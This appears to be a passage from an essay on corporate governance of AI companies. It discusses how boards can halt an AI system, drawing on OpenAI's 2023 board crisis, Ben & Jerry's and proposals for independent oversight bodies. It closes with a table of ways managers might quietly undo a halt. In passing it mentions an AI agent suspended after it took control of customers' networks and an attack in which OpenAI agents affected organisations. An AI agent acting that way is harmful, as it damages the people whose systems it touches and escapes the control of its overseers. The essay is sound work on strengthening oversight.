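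A board is likely to receive a warning before there is proof. Investors and directors may then disagree about whether the danger is real, and investors who honestly think it isn't would see the directors as unreasonable. Fried and Reiter are therefore too reassuring when they doubt that investors would use their power over the trust if humanity were really at risk.

The more common criticism is that guardians give in to financial pressure. Fried and Reiter cite several scholars who make it, including Roberto Tallarita, who argued after the Altman affair that even creative structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive when a company needs so much cash. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance", adds that employees paid in shares will care more about profit than about the mission. On this view, the guardians' legal powers matter little because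 the company cannot operate without its investors and staff.

In 2023, OpenAI's directors put the whole company at risk and then gave in to the people with money at stake, which fits both the fear that guardians do too much and the fear that they do too little. But the episode is weak evidence about how guardians would use a power to halt a system, since safety was not the stated reason and no system was halted. Ben & Jerry's is a second case, even further from AI safety. Cases where a board intervened quietly and succeeded would also be much harder to find. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee twice requested delays, and that nobody pushed back, is a small piece of evidence that they exist.

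The five days do show that a decision can easily fail when the people who must carry it out can leave together and take the work with them. Dismissing a popular chief executive is much more likely to create that risk than withholding a model. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its staff kept their jobs, their shares and their leader, and no revolt is publicly known to have followed.

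### What might have made the decision hold

If the directors had published fuller reasons, including the startup fund and the false legal clearance, they would have had a better chance of keeping the support of Murati and Microsoft. Naming incidents might have exposed the executives who had complained, and Toner says employees were afraid to go against Altman. But the directors could have briefed Nadella and Murati in confidence. Reasons alone would have been less likely to persuade hundreds of employees who were about to sell shares. A board that halts a model has an easier task, because it can usually publish a test result without exposing anyone.

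The directors prepared evidence before the vote but did not test it. Sutskever said in his deposition that Murati had supplied most of the screenshots, so much of the case depended on two people, both of whom changed sides in public. An outside investigator could have interviewed other executives and asked the company's lawyers whether they had cleared the model to skip its review. The directors could have put Altman on leave for two weeks while this happened. He might still have rallied the staff, but they would have been protesting an inquiry rather than a final decision.

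Toner said on *The TED AI Show* that the directors did not do this because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board if he learned of their plans, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. They therefore had independent legal advice, though the lawyers may not have warned them about Microsoft and the staff. Independent funding would have paid for an investigation, but it could not have replaced Microsoft's computing or matched what employees hoped to get for their shares.

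An overseer funded by the company it oversees can lose that funding during a dispute. Ben & Jerry's directors alleged in 2022 that Unilever had refused to pay them during their first lawsuit. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight.

Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, propose that AI companies create outside bodies with irrevocable funding and the power to make binding decisions. These bodies would choose their own members, apply standards that the company could not change for its convenience, and publish their reasoning. The company would have to respond publicly even to their non-binding recommendations. By the Oversight Board's own count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations.

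Such a body could have helped at OpenAI before the crisis, by ruling on whether a model could skip its safety review. It would probably have had no say over who ran the company, and a binding decision would not have stopped employees from leaving, since the old board's decision was binding too. Meta's experience is also weak evidence of how a company would respond to an expensive ruling, because restoring or removing a post costs Meta almost nothing.

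Agreeing on interim leadership before the vote would probably have made the most difference. OpenAI announced three chief executives in five days: Murati, Shear and then Altman again. If the directors had shown Murati their reasons and asked her to serve before they voted, they would have learned that she wanted Altman to stay. They could then have found someone else, improved their case or put off the vote. They might also have waited for the share sale to close, which would have removed one reason for staff to revolt.

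A board that expects its chief executive to resist a halt can prepare in the same way. It needs a replacement who has seen the evidence, has agreed to take over, and is acceptable to the engineers and the company's main cloud supplier. If nobody will take the job on those terms, the directors should know that before they announce anything.

### How a halt ends without a vote

The revolt at OpenAI was public, so the directors knew they were losing. Managers can also undo a halt gradually, through decisions that each look minor, and directors may not notice. The table uses the earlier example of the invented company that suspended its network agent.

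| Sign | How it might happen | What the directors can require |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Managers release the agent's core as a "configuration assistant" and say the halt doesn't cover it | A list of every product and internal use that the halt covers, which only the board can shorten |
| Repeated exemptions | Hospitals get a second 72 hours, then a third, and banks ask for the same | A vote on every renewal, and a regular figure for how much the agent is still being used |
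| An altered threshold | The restart test shrinks from 1,000 attempts to 200, or managers reclassify a successful attack as unrealistic | The original test result alongside any new one, and a vote on any change |
| Removal of the people who reported the problem | The engineer who found the fault moves to another team or loses their job | Notice before the change, and a private conversation with the engineer |

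The usage figure is especially useful because it does not depend on what managers call the product. If the agent handles 2% of its normal workload in the first week and 15% in the third, the halt is ending, regardless of how each exemption is described.

Managers can comply with the wording of a board's decision and still defeat its purpose, as happened at Ben & Jerry's. The board wanted to announce the end of the Israeli licence without promising any further sales there. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Nobody renewed the licence, but the ice cream stayed on sale because Unilever sold the business to the licensee, which then no longer needed a licence. Directors who halt an AI system should therefore name the product they are switching off and also state the result they want,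 such as "no customer's network is under this agent's control".

Murati's testimony about the false legal clearance shows how an informal exemption can work. Someone says the lawyers have approved it, and the work goes ahead unless a colleague checks. If each exemption had to be in writing and name the person who approved it, a false claim would be much easier to catch.

Changing a threshold is harder to judge, because engineers may learn during a halt that the original test was badly designed. Any replacement test should be at least as likely to catch the fault, and someone who doesn't want the product back on sale should confirm this. Directors should be most suspicious of a new test proposed just after the system has failed the old one.

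A company can have a good reason to dismiss someone who raised a concern, so a dismissal doesn't prove that managers are undoing a halt. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whether or not the dismissals were justified, OpenAI was still notifying organisations its agents had affected when it lost two people who knew the incident well. If a board needs such people to judge whether a system is ready to restart, it can require managers to consult it before dismissing them.
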